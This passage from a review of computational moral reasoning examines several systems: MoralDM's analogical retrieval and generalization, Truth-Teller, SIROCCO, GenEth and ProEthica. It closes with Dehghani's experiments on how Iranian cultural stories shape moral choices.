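| Preventing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new dilemma scores 8 with the stored restaurant case and 5 with the train case. MAC/FAC also scales the vectors to equal length, so that descriptions don't score higher just for being long, and the scores become 1.00 and 0.67. The restaurant case gets a perfect score because a content vector records that something was thrown but not what was thrown at what.

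In the second stage, SME compares the few best candidates with the new dilemma in full. The original program passes on the top scorer and any case scoring within 10% of it. In this example, the train case scores below 0.9, so the one precedent with the right answer never reaches SME. Blass and Forbus's version passes on up to three cases, again only if their scores are close to the best. The first stage still has to score every case, but each takes so little computation that the method could handle a large library.

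Forbus and colleagues designed MAC/FAC to model human memory, including its weaknesses. In one of the experiments they simulated, participants read 32 stories and about a week later read new ones that resembled some of them. The new story reminded people of the old one 12% of the time when only the plot was similar, and 53% of the time when the characters and objects were similar but the plot was different. Yet people judged these surface matches to be a poor basis for inference. MAC/FAC also retrieved surface matches more often, but the gap was smaller. It retrieved the original story for 89% of the surface matches and 67% of the plot matches.

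That is a success for a theory of memory, but a program that has to decide whom to save needs a way to correct for it.

### How merged cases lose their details

Blass and Forbus address this by searching generalizations, which a program called SAGE (Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine) builds from solved cases. When a new case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar stored case or generalization. If the similarity is above a set threshold, SAGE merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the new case separately, and later cases may merge with it.

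A generalization keeps every fact from its members, each with a probability equal to the share of members that contain it. Where the members have different things in the same role, such as a bomb and a train, SAGE replaces them with an abstract placeholder. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) gives the example of merging two sketches of arches. Facts found in both sketches have a probability of 1, and facts found in only one have a probability of 0.5.

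Suppose SAGE merges the four dilemmas in which the action targets the threat, starting with the bomb on the patio. The probabilities of some of the facts would change like this:

| Fact | Bomb only | Add the train | Add the virus | Add the torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action prevents a greater harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The action sends the threat elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The victims die | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
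| The threat is a bomb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The threat is a train | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

When SME matches a case to a generalization, it ignores facts whose probability falls below a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, for instance, the bomb would still count after two cases but not after three. A bomb in a new dilemma would then no longer improve its match with this generalization.

This works only if SAGE merges the right cases. If it merged the two restaurant dilemmas, the bomb, an incidental detail, would keep a probability of 1, while the morally important fact that the harm is a means would drop to 0.5. This could happen because SAGE merges cases by similarity, and Blass and Forbus didn't sort them into permissible and forbidden ones beforehand. Neither their paper nor its supplement lists which cases SAGE merged.

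### Eight dilemmas and four ways to search

The 2015 experiment included eight dilemmas in four pairs. For each dilemma, three of the other seven have the same answer for the same reason. The remaining four, including the other dilemma in its pair, have the opposite answer, and Blass and Forbus call these confounds.

They tested each dilemma with every possible library drawn from the other seven. There are 127 such libraries for each dilemma, not counting the empty one, so each way of searching had 1,016 trials. The program searched in four ways:

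- It matched the new dilemma with every stored case in full, as the older MoralDM had done. This was the baseline.
- It used MAC/FAC to search the single cases.
- It used MAC/FAC to search SAGE's generalizations.
- It used MAC/FAC to search the generalizations and the single cases together.

Before searching, the program ran hand-written rules to establish facts about the new dilemma, such as whether each option violates a protected value. The researchers had also added the correct decision and a justification to each stored case. Blass and Forbus translate the justification for throwing the bomb roughly as follows. Both options violate a protected value, and neither affects significantly more people than the other. You are directly responsible for throwing the bomb but not for doing nothing. Throwing it prevents a bad outcome, and the harm it causes is not the means of preventing that outcome.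 Therefore throwing it is right.

One of these statements is odd, because doing nothing kills nine people and throwing the bomb kills one. Perhaps the rule requires a larger ratio for a difference to be significant, but the justification still gives no weight to the eight additional lives.

After finding a match, the program checked it for consistency and rejected it if it implied anything known to be false in the new dilemma. After a rejection, the program tried the next best match. If every match failed, it removed the rejected cases from the library and searched once more.

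Searching generalizations proved exactly as accurate as matching every case. With libraries of one to four cases, the methods did not differ significantly. With five to seven, exhaustive matching and generalizations did significantly better than the other two methods. These are the results for the full library of seven and the share of all trials that needed a second retrieval:

| What the program searched | Correct with seven cases | Second retrieval |
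|---|---|---|
| Every case, matched in full | 8 of 8 | Not applicable |
| Generalizations | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Generalizations and single cases | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Single cases | 6 of 8 | 35% |

Single cases did best in the middle of the range of library sizes, with nearly 100% correct at four cases and 75% at seven. According to Blass and Forbus, four worked best because a library of that size almost always contained a suitable case, and two retrievals were enough to cover nearly all of it. With seven cases, all four confounds were present, and the program could use up both retrievals on them before it reached a suitable precedent. MAC/FAC returns at most three mappings at a time, and several of them may come from the same case.

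The researchers nevertheless expect single cases to perform steadily better as the library grows. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, since a larger library would normally contain more confounds as well as more suitable cases.

The rise in accuracy with library size is little evidence of learning. No method could solve the dilemma without a suitable case, meaning one with the same answer. The chance that a library contains at least one is 43% with one case, 71% with two, 89% with three and 97% with four. With five or more it is certain, because there are only four confounds. If a program answered correctly exactly when the library held a suitable case, its accuracy would correlate at 0.40 with the size of the library and at 0.64 with the number of suitable cases. Blass and Forbus report the same correlations for generalizations. So this search apparently never missed a suitable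 case, and its accuracy rose because larger libraries were more likely to have one.

About 12% of the trials had no suitable case in the library, so a second retrieval could not have helped. In the remaining trials, generalizations saved the program some work. The number of consistency checks per dilemma also rose with the size of the library when the program searched single cases, but not when it searched only generalizations. This is the experiment's best evidence that the method might scale, though a library of seven is far too small to establish it.

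The significance tests make the evidence for generalizations over single cases look stronger than it is. The 1,016 trials reuse the same eight dilemmas, and when all seven other cases are available, the gap is only two dilemmas. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary.

### Whether the program worked out double effect

Blass and Forbus write that their system followed double effect "without being given it explicitly", much as people can follow the principle without being able to put it into words. This is true in the narrow sense that the program had no rule forbidding harm as a means and allowing it as a side effect.

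But the hand-written rules did determine whether the harm in each dilemma was a means. They recorded the answer as `usedAsMeansToPreventNegOutcome`, and it appeared in the justification of each stored case. The two justifications in the restaurant pair have the same structure except for this condition, which holds in one and fails in the other.

The consistency check rules out the remaining wrong matches. Suppose the new dilemma is about throwing the guest, and the program retrieves the case about throwing the bomb. By analogy, the stored justification would also apply to the guest, including the statement that the harm is not a means. The hand-written rules have already established that it is a means, so the program rejects the match. It also rejects a match when the harm is a means in the stored case but not in the new dilemma. Whether the harm is a means divides the eight dilemmas exactly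 as the participants' answers do, so any case that passes the check has the right decision.

Blass and Forbus acknowledge that the check allowed the program to give only a right answer or none. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how often the search found a suitable case before it stopped, not how well the program distinguishes permissible actions from forbidden ones, because the rules and the check had already determined that distinction.

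With the same facts, a programmer could have written the principle in two lines:

```
act         if  prevents_harm  and  not harm_is_means
do_nothing  if  harm_is_means
```

These rules would solve all eight dilemmas with an empty case library. The result also cannot be due to SAGE in particular, since exhaustive matching over single cases did equally well without generalizations. SAGE helped by finding a usable precedent faster.

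The check is also only as reliable as the facts it receives. The justifications use `uninferredSentence`, so if the rules failed to infer that the guest's death was a means, the program would treat it as a side effect, and the case about throwing the bomb would pass. The facts don't include consent either. If the guest volunteered, many people might judge the dilemma differently, but the program would still match it to cases in which nobody had asked the victims.

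Blass and Forbus suggest that the program might eventually learn such facts through generalization too. A stronger test of their claim would describe who does what to whom but leave out the ready-made fact about means, so that the program could make mistakes and would have to find the distinction in the cases.

McLure and colleagues' program ALIGN comes closer to this, although they tested it on sketches and maps. It searches for near-misses, which are pairs of very similar examples with different labels, and turns their differences into hypotheses about where a category ends. For instance, if an arch and a false arch differed only in whether two of the blocks touch, the hypothesis would be that those blocks must not touch in an arch. ALIGN drops a hypothesis that later examples contradict.

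On 44 sketches, generalizations without near-misses were 55% accurate, no better than single examples, and near-misses raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. On 60 map regions, such as bays and straits, the best accuracy was 62% without near-misses and 77% with them. Merging cases was therefore not enough to tell similar ones apart in these tasks. The two restaurant dilemmas would make a good near-miss if their descriptions included the difference between them in some form.

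### Chaining analogies together

Even with better retrieval, someone has to add the unstated facts, as Blass and Forbus did when they specified that the bus passengers die. In *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass (2016) proposed letting the program fill such gaps by repeated analogy. It would retrieve a small piece of everyday knowledge, add the implications to the description, and use the longer description to retrieve the next piece. If a story said that someone dropped a brick on a man, the program would infer by one analogy that the man was hurt and by another that he became unhappy.

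Blass wanted to use this in a new MoralDM that would learn one person's morals through conversation. The user would tell it a moral story. The program would collect similar stories from other people, ask which ones illustrated the same principle, and treat the rest as near-misses. It would then predict the user's judgments. Blass would consider a moral topic mastered once the predictions consistently matched the user's answers and the core facts of the generalization had stopped changing. He left open whether SAGE could capture moral subtleties and how the program would find the right piece of knowledge at each step.

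The part that he and Forbus went on to build and test was the common-sense reasoning. Blass and Forbus, in *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*, gave a program 32 common-sense units, each with two to eight facts. They tested it on seven questions from COPA, a set of questions that each offer two possible causes or results of an event. One asks why a mother called an ambulance: because her son lost his cat, or because he fell out of bed? The program reaches the answer through three units:

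1. People call an ambulance when someone they love is hurt, so someone she loves was hurt.
2. Mothers love their sons, so it may have been her son.
3. Falling out of bed hurts, so he may have fallen out of bed.

The program stores these inferences apart from the original facts, because any of them could be wrong. Another of its inferences about the ambulance was that a loud concert had hurt someone's ears.

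The program answered six of the seven questions. It initially missed the ambulance question because the language system didn't work out that "his" in "his bed" referred to the son, but it answered correctly after the researchers removed the facts about possession. Every answer took two or three analogies, so the chaining contributed. But the researchers had picked the questions and written the units to cover them, along with some distractors. They also had to edit thirteen units substantially by hand and make some edits to the causal statements in the other nineteen. Systems based on word statistics had scored between 63% and 70% on COPA, and they could attempt the whole test.

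Later work made units easier to add. In *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning*, Blass and Forbus (2016) taught them to the program through stories of one to three sentences in simplified English. *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning* applied such instruction to COPA problems and examined how to control the chain of inferences. No published work appears to have tested chaining on a moral dilemma or completed the program that would learn one person's morals.

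Chaining would also make the system depend more on the consistency check. A mistaken guess about a concert does little harm in a multiple-choice question if none of the answers mentions a concert, but in a dilemma, a mistaken guess about whether a death was needed to save the others could supply the fact that the check relies on to reject a bad precedent.

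## Other ways of learning from solved cases

MoralDM finds similar solved cases and copies their decision to the new dilemma. Other programs use solved cases more cautiously. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, both from the University of Pittsburgh, present material from cases and leave the decision to a person. MedEthEx and GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, derive a general rule from a set of cases and use it to decide.

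| Program | What it takes from solved cases | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | The decision | A decision about the new dilemma |
| Truth-Teller | The reasons for and against each option | A written comparison of two dilemmas |
| SIROCCO | The links that experts drew between principles and facts | Principles and past cases that may be relevant |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Ethicists' verdicts, with scores for the duties at stake | A rule that ranks the options |

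### Comparing the reasons in two dilemmas

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley took the idea from medical ethics, where some ethicists had revived casuistry, the practice of resolving a moral problem by comparing it with cases whose answers are clear. One of these ethicists, Carson Strong, had set out a procedure for casuistry, and Truth-Teller carries out only the comparing part of it. In the full procedure, the ethicist finds a clear case for each option in which that option would be right, then works out which of these cases the problem most resembles in the respects that matter morally.

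Someone first has to encode each dilemma as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and the reasons for each. The program has a hierarchy of about 80 relationships, such as professional and family ties. A second hierarchy sorts reasons under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

In the paper's main example, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that he has never handled, and he has to decide whether to admit his inexperience. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and learns halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old. Should Terry ignore it? Truth-Teller compares the two dilemmas in four phases:

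1. *Alignment.* The program pairs up similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry ought to enforce the rules of the game. Both reasons come under fairness, so they match. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. *Qualification.* The program labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. A client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing players place in a coach, so fairness is a stronger reason for Victor.
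3. *Marshaling.* The program assigns the pair to one of five kinds of comparison, which determines the likenesses and differences it will present.
4. *Interpretation.* It turns the selected points into English.

The finished text has an argument for each man. Victor has the stronger duty of fairness. But Terry has the children to think of, his team's advantage is probably small, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and altruistic, while Victor may also be hoping for his client's goodwill. The program doesn't conclude that either of them should tell the truth.

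It also avoids putting every consideration on one scale. A reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It also counts as stronger if it is ahead on at least one of the other labels and behind on none. If one reason involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, the program leaves them unranked, so nobody has to decide how much altruism a given amount of trust is worth. (As printed, the rule could rank two reasons above each other, if one had more critical consequences and the other involved more trust. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant critical consequences to take priority.)

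Truth-Teller sometimes finds that two dilemmas are hard to compare. In another example, a murderer asks Josh where Josh's neighbour lives. The neighbour is the murderer's only surviving ex-wife. When the program compares Josh with Victor, it reports that Josh's decision is a matter of life and death and that Victor's reasons are far less critical. It then lists those reasons without arguing that either man has the stronger case for telling the truth. A similar test might have ruled out MoralDM's analogy between the factory and the refugee camps, since one dilemma threatens jobs and the other threatens lives.

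McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They mixed in two comparisons written by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics, without telling the ethicists which ones. In a second round, the ethicists gave a single set of grades to five texts together, each comparing Victor's case with a different case.

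| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all including Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The program's texts scored lower on average than the human ones, but two of them scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two human texts, and they covered different pairs of cases. Strong was one of the graders, so at least one grader already favoured the method.

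In their written comments, the ethicists criticized Truth-Teller for never considering how a comparison would change if the facts were different. Several also distrusted its more abstract matches, and one questioned why the program treated improving one's professional status and making money as the same kind of reason, "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley thought a better hierarchy might help, but they also wondered whether people thinking about a dilemma mostly look for exact matches.

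### Principles defined by their cases

A person has to choose both dilemmas for Truth-Teller. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches a library of engineering-ethics cases for ones relevant to a new problem. The cases come from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which created a Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board's seven members, all licensed engineers, give opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The board's collection now has more than 650 opinions.

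The code contains broad principles, such as the duty to hold public safety paramount. These principles are open-textured, meaning that their wording doesn't specify which facts fall under them. An intensional definition would state the conditions a situation must meet for a principle to apply. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define principles this way so that a program could apply them by deduction.

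An extensional definition gives the meaning of a term by listing what it applies to. For example, "Nordic country" can be defined by naming the countries. McLaren noticed that the experts do something similar when they explain their opinions, because they connect principles to specific facts. Over many opinions, these connections show what each principle means in practice.

Suppose an engineer promised a client secrecy and then found faulty wiring that could injure the tenants. The board decides that the safety principle required her to warn them. Its explanation links the principle to three facts: she knew of a danger, the people at risk didn't, and she had promised not to disclose it. Later, another engineer learns under a similar promise that the soil beneath a school is contaminated. The hazards differ, but the same three facts are present, so the safety principle and the board's earlier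 opinion are both relevant.

SIROCCO looks for such connections in stages. A person first describes the new case in a restricted language, using a web tool that helps different people encode cases consistently. The program then quickly searches for stored cases with the same kinds of facts, much like the first stage of MAC/FAC. Next, it compares the best candidates in more detail, including who did what and in what order. Finally, it uses the board's links in the matched cases to suggest principles and further cases to consult.

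McLaren compared SIROCCO with a full-text search program and with a reduced version of SIROCCO that ignored the board's links between principles and facts. The full program was better than both at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new case. McLaren and Ashley also report in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that the links improved accuracy. The comparison with the reduced version is more informative because that version differed from the full program only in the links. The text search program also lacked the hand-encoded descriptions, which could explain part of its lower accuracy.

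Even when SIROCCO retrieves a relevant precedent, it doesn't determine which side is right. An engineer who wanted to keep the client's secret could cite the wiring opinion too, arguing that contaminated soil is a less immediate danger than a fire.

### Turning verdicts into a rule

The Andersons wanted a program that could reach a verdict, and they started from the theory of prima facie duties, which holds that each duty is binding unless another overrides it. The theory's defenders say it is obvious which duty should prevail in a particular case, but they give no general rule for deciding. The Andersons tried to infer such a rule from ethicists' verdicts.

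MedEthEx and GenEth use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. A learned rule has to cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. MedEthEx, a prototype from 2006, applied the method to patients who refuse treatment. It learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. GenEth extends the method to other subjects. The 2019 system by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi also learns its ethical rules this way.

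Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, explain GenEth with a robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine. If a resident refuses, the robot must choose whether to notify a human overseer, such as a nurse. Each option receives a score for every duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In one case, notifying scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), which means that notifying is 2 degrees better at preventing harm and 2 degrees worse at respecting autonomy. Notifying is the right choice in this case.

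The robot also has a duty to benefit the resident. The next table adds that duty to the case above (case A) and includes an invented case B, in which the medicine would only make the resident somewhat more comfortable. Each number is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit | 0 | 2 |
| Autonomy | −2 | −2 |
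| Ethicists' verdict | Notify | Do not notify |

The learner can start from the most general rule, "always notify". That is wrong for case B, so it searches for a minimum score that would exclude B and keep A. Autonomy can't separate them because both cases score −2. A minimum benefit of 3 would exclude both cases. The rule "notify if the difference in preventing harm is at least 1" excludes only B, so the learner adopts it.

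Suppose the ethicists add a case C in which missing the medicine would deprive the resident of a very large benefit, a difference of 4, and they agree that the robot should notify. The rule doesn't cover C because no harm is involved. The learner adds an alternative condition, a difference in benefit of at least 3, which covers C and still excludes B.

These two conditions are also the first two clauses of the rule that GenEth learned from the actual training cases, where Δ (delta) stands for the difference between the options:

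```
notify  if  Δharm ≥ 1
        or  Δbenefit ≥ 3
        or  (Δharm ≥ −1  and  Δbenefit ≥ −3  and  Δautonomy ≥ −1)
```

Δharm is the difference in how well the options *prevent* harm, so a higher number is better. The third clause covers situations where notifying reduces autonomy little or not at all. All three clauses are easy to inspect, and a user can trace each one to the cases that produced it.

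GenEth makes its rule as general as the training cases permit, so the third clause can favour notifying even when it is worse in every respect. For example, scores of −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy meet all three of the clause's conditions. Swapping the options changes the scores to 1, 3 and 1, which satisfy the first clause, so the rule also favours not notifying. At best, the robot would treat the two options as equally good. Perhaps no such case could occur in a care home, but the training cases did not require the rule to exclude it.

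The scores can change while the rule stays the same. In a scenario the Andersons describe, a resident is busy talking and wants to take his medicine later. Little is at stake, so the robot accepts the delay. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine. When he ignores the robot this time, it finds a nurse.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulated Nao robot, which chose among six actions such as charging itself and notifying an overseer. The robot could justify a choice by stating how two options compared on each duty and which part of the rule applied. But Dennis and Fisher point out that in demonstrations of this and similar systems, either evidence-gathering is very simple or an oracle replaces it, meaning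 a stand-in that supplies facts in the right form. Someone therefore still has to judge whether an hour of pain counts as one degree of harm.

The Andersons validate GenEth's rules with an "Ethical Turing Test". An ethicist and the machine answer the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. Like MoralDM's scores, this test measures agreement, but with ethicists instead of most participants in an experiment. The Andersons expect ethicists to agree about most of what a care robot does, and they think it would be unwise to let machines act where there is no consensus. By that standard, a program should not direct food convoys until ethicists agree about the starvation dilemma.

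### Which likenesses matter

The Andersons argue that a machine needs a general rule because nobody could list every ethically preferable action, while McLaren argues that it needs cases because general principles are too vague for a machine to apply. Their disagreement reflects an older one in philosophy about whether similarities between two cases can guide judgment without a principle that determines which similarities matter.

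Any two dilemmas are alike in countless ways. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, the philosopher Norbert Paulo (2019) therefore argues that however many features two cases share, this gives no reason to judge them alike unless the features are morally relevant. He uses a pair of cases from Peter Singer. Most people think that a passer-by must save a child drowning in a pond, even at the cost of a new suit, yet many think it acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could have fed a starving child abroad. The two situations look nothing alike until someone describes both as chances to help a child at a small cost.

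Structure mapping is better than a simple count here because the pond and the famine share a chain of relations, in which an action requires a small sacrifice and prevents a death. But a shared structure can also be morally irrelevant, as when the method matches lost jobs to lost lives, so Paulo's objection still applies.

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, whose work Paulo builds on, describe how people can discover relevance without first stating a principle. One of their examples is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter in the Second World War who collapsed, close to death, at a family's door. The mother reluctantly decided to surrender him because the Nazis would murder the family if they discovered the rescue. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in danger. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could find no morally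 relevant difference between him and Jan, so she changed her mind.

Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. A person notices that they respond differently to two similar cases and looks for a difference that would justify it. In Singer's example, they might suggest distance. If distance doesn't affect their intuitions, the two responses conflict, and the person either revises one or proposes another difference. For instance, they might say that other people could feed the starving child. Singer answers by adding idle bystanders to the pond case, whose presence doesn't seem to excuse the passer-by.

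Paulo thinks this account of how people compare similar cases is largely correct but covers too little. Moral problems usually come one at a time, without a matching case that someone has judged differently. Some dilemmas also involve no inconsistency. During the Second World War, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. Both choices were defensible, and the student's difficulty was that he couldn't do both. The method also relies on felt responses to imagined cases, so a computer program would need a person to supply those responses or a collection of verdicts from which to predict them.

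Paulo's own proposal combines consistency reasoning with casuistry and borrows from the common law, in which courts follow earlier decisions. Each solved case produces a tentative rule. Later cases that clearly fall under the rule need no analogy, so analogy matters most while there are few precedents. If the rule seems wrong for a new case, a reasoner can *distinguish* the case by narrowing the rule. Paulo follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in requiring that the new rule be the old one with a condition added and that it still justify the earlier decision.

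In the restaurant dilemmas, for example, suppose that the case of throwing the bomb onto the patio has produced the rule "act if this saves more lives". This rule would also permit throwing a guest onto the bomb, so a casuist narrows it to "act if this saves more lives and the harm is not the means". The narrower rule satisfies both of Raz's constraints, but so does "act if this saves more lives and the victim is outdoors", since the patio is outdoors and the bomb is inside.

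Paulo acknowledges that the constraints only limit the options, and he would use consistency reasoning to choose among the possible rules. In this example, one could imagine both the guest and the bomb on the patio and ask whether throwing the guest onto the bomb is now acceptable. If it isn't, being outdoors was irrelevant. The Andersons improve a rule with a similar method, which they based on the approach of the philosopher John Rawls. According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, that approach generalizes from intuitions about particular cases and then tests the generalizations on further cases. Both methods use verdicts on further cases as evidence of what matters, so they don't have to start with a principle.

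A defender of principles could object that verdicts alone can't settle a new case, because any list of past applications fits many different rules, as the patio example shows, and choosing the right one seems to require a principle. The best reply is that principles have open texture. A principle such as "protect public safety" doesn't determine which likeness matters either until someone decides which dangers count, and experts decide that by applying it to cases. Their explanations also identify which facts led to the verdict. SIROCCO's advantage over its stripped-down version gives this reply some support, but it shows only that the board's explanations help to predict what is relevant, not that they are morally right.

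McLaren goes further in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), arguing that tools such as first-order logic are not applicable because ethical principles resist formal deduction. This seems too strong, since GenEth can apply its rule by simple deduction once it has the scores. But a person has to use judgment to assign the scores, and the open texture reappears at that step. If two ethicists disagree about whether a resident's discomfort is harm or merely a lost benefit, they will get different answers from the rule and cannot use it to choose between them.

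### Precedents and language models

All these programs depend on people to encode cases by hand, so researchers have begun to give that job to language models. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents a system that builds on SIROCCO and uses opinions from the same engineering board. A language model reads an opinion and extracts nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal set of defined concepts, restricts how the model can classify them.

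The ProEthica demonstration uses a case about an engineer who relied on AI in design work. In three passes, the model extracted more than 130 items, including the engineer's lack of competence in AI, the obligation to verify AI-generated designs and the action of using AI without verification. The user reviewed the results, edited several definitions, approved new concepts and corrected a causal link. ProEthica then identified conflicts, such as the one between efficiency and competence, and alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist. It also compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

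In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) measured how well the system finds precedents. They converted each extracted component into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Because the system compares each kind of component separately, a user can look for cases with the same principles but different actions. On 119 cases, the structured methods found the board's cited precedents 3 to 8 times as often as expected by chance, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of the opinions.

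These multiples show that the system does better than random choice, but how useful it is in practice depends on how often random choice succeeds. If random choice recovered 5% of the cited precedents, for example, the system would recover 15% to 40% and miss most of them. The board's citations are also an imperfect standard, because its members may overlook a relevant opinion among hundreds, and a useful suggestion would then count as a mistake. Like SIROCCO, the system retrieves precedents for a committee, so the result is not evidence that a language model would judge new cases well.

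ProEthica keeps some advantages of hand-built systems. It works from real precedents, and a user can see which principles or roles made two cases similar. It also handles differences in wording better, since the embeddings of words like `borrowed` and `lent` would probably be close. But an embedding doesn't explain why two items are close, and a user who approves new concepts or edits definitions can still influence which similarities the system later finds.

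The method mainly loses the mapping between cases, which MoralDM needs to determine which option a stored decision supports. It compares components separately, so it leaves out how they fit together. The two restaurant dilemmas would have almost the same roles, principles and events. Their actions would differ, but the score wouldn't show that this difference reverses the verdict. The method is closer to the first stage of MAC/FAC, except that it looks for similar meanings instead of shared names.

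ProEthica could add a second stage in which a structural matcher compares the few precedents that the embeddings select, much as SIROCCO compared cases that people had encoded by hand. The matcher could use the causal links and order of events that ProEthica's extraction already records.

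## A culture's stories as a case library

An ethics board supplied SIROCCO's solved cases and ethicists supplied GenEth's, but most people have never read an ethics opinion. Dehghani proposes that people get some of their cases from the stories they grew up with. A moral story describes a dilemma, what the hero chose and why the choice was admirable, so it has much the same parts as a solved case in MoralDM. On this account, people apply the hero's choice by analogy when they meet a new situation with the same structure. People who know different stories should then judge some dilemmas differently, and a programmer should be able to reproduce part of the difference by changing only the stories in the program's library.

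Islamic law has a formal version of this kind of reasoning, called *qiyas*. Suppose a jurist has to decide whether Muslims may drink nabidh, an alcoholic drink made from dates. The Qur'an forbids wine, and the jurist identifies intoxication as the reason. Nabidh also intoxicates, so the ban extends to it. Unlike SME, the jurist has to state which shared feature justifies the ruling, and a merely physical likeness would not be enough.

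Psychologists disagree about how much children learn from moral stories. Darcia Narvaez and colleagues had schoolchildren and university students read such stories and pick similar ones from a list. Younger children were less likely than older participants to pick a story with the same theme, and at every age the most popular choice had the same actions but a different theme. Narvaez concluded that stories can't improve children's moral understanding if children miss the point. Dehghani replies that young children rely on surface similarity in all kinds of analogies and notice relations more as they learn. A child who hears a story many times may therefore understand it later.

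### Three stories about sacrifice

To find stories that Iranians know well, Dehghani asked 199 of them online to list the top ten cultural and moral stories they could think of. He set aside religious and political stories and kept the ones people mentioned most, all of which praised sacrifice. He used three:

- Pourya Vali, the most famous wrestler of his time, overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money and buy a house. He loses the match on purpose.
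- Hossein Fahmideh, a boy who has sneaked into the army during the Iran–Iraq war, throws himself under an Iraqi tank with a grenade and stops the advance.
- Dehghan Fadakar, a farmer, finds rocks on a railway line. He sets his coat on fire and stands in front of an approaching train to warn the driver.

The experiments never showed participants these stories. Participants instead read a new dilemma that resembled one of them, in one of these versions:

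| What changed | Like Pourya Vali | Like Hossein Fahmideh | Like Dehghan Fadakar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A ping-pong champion could lose so that his opponent can afford to marry. | A boy in the Bosnian war could stop a convoy of enemy buses. | A man with a flashlight could warn a bus about a collapsed bridge. |
| Structure | A wrestler could lose so that his opponent can buy his mother expensive clothes. | The boy's commander could order other units to attack the tanks. | The station manager could reroute the train, and standing on the track could bring the farmer fame and money. |
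| Both | Ping-pong and expensive clothes | Buses and help from other units | The bus, a possible new route and a reward |
| Sacred value | The champion's mother prays that he will keep his title, and the challenger could lose. | The boy is a Serb and the convoy is Bosnian. | Not tested |

Dehghani predicted that Iranians would still choose sacrifice if only surface details changed, because the hero's reasons would still apply, but that a change in structure would block the analogy. Dehghani expected Americans, who don't know the stories, to answer all versions alike.

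The participants were 364 Iranians, who were University of Tehran students or in their last year of high school, and 48 Northwestern undergraduates. They first said what the person in the dilemma should do, then named any story it reminded them of and listed similarities and differences. The American versions used different names and sports.

### What the participants chose

The first two experiments also appeared in a 2009 conference paper by Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues, *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*. The dissertation adds the one about the farmer. These are the shares of participants who chose sacrifice:

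| What changed | Vali: Iranians | Vali: Americans | Fahmideh: Iranians | Fahmideh: Americans | Farmer: Iranians | Farmer: Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 83% | 7% | 50% | 33% | 83% | 46% |
| Structure | 65% | 0% | 32% | 17% | 56% | 37% |
| Both | 82% | 0% | 45% | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Sacred value | 68% | 0% | 30% | 22% | – | – |

For all three stories, Iranians chose sacrifice significantly more often when only the surface had changed than when only the structure had changed. The difference was clearest for the farmer story (p < 0.001). Americans' answers did not differ significantly between versions, and the two groups' patterns of answers across versions differed significantly for every story.

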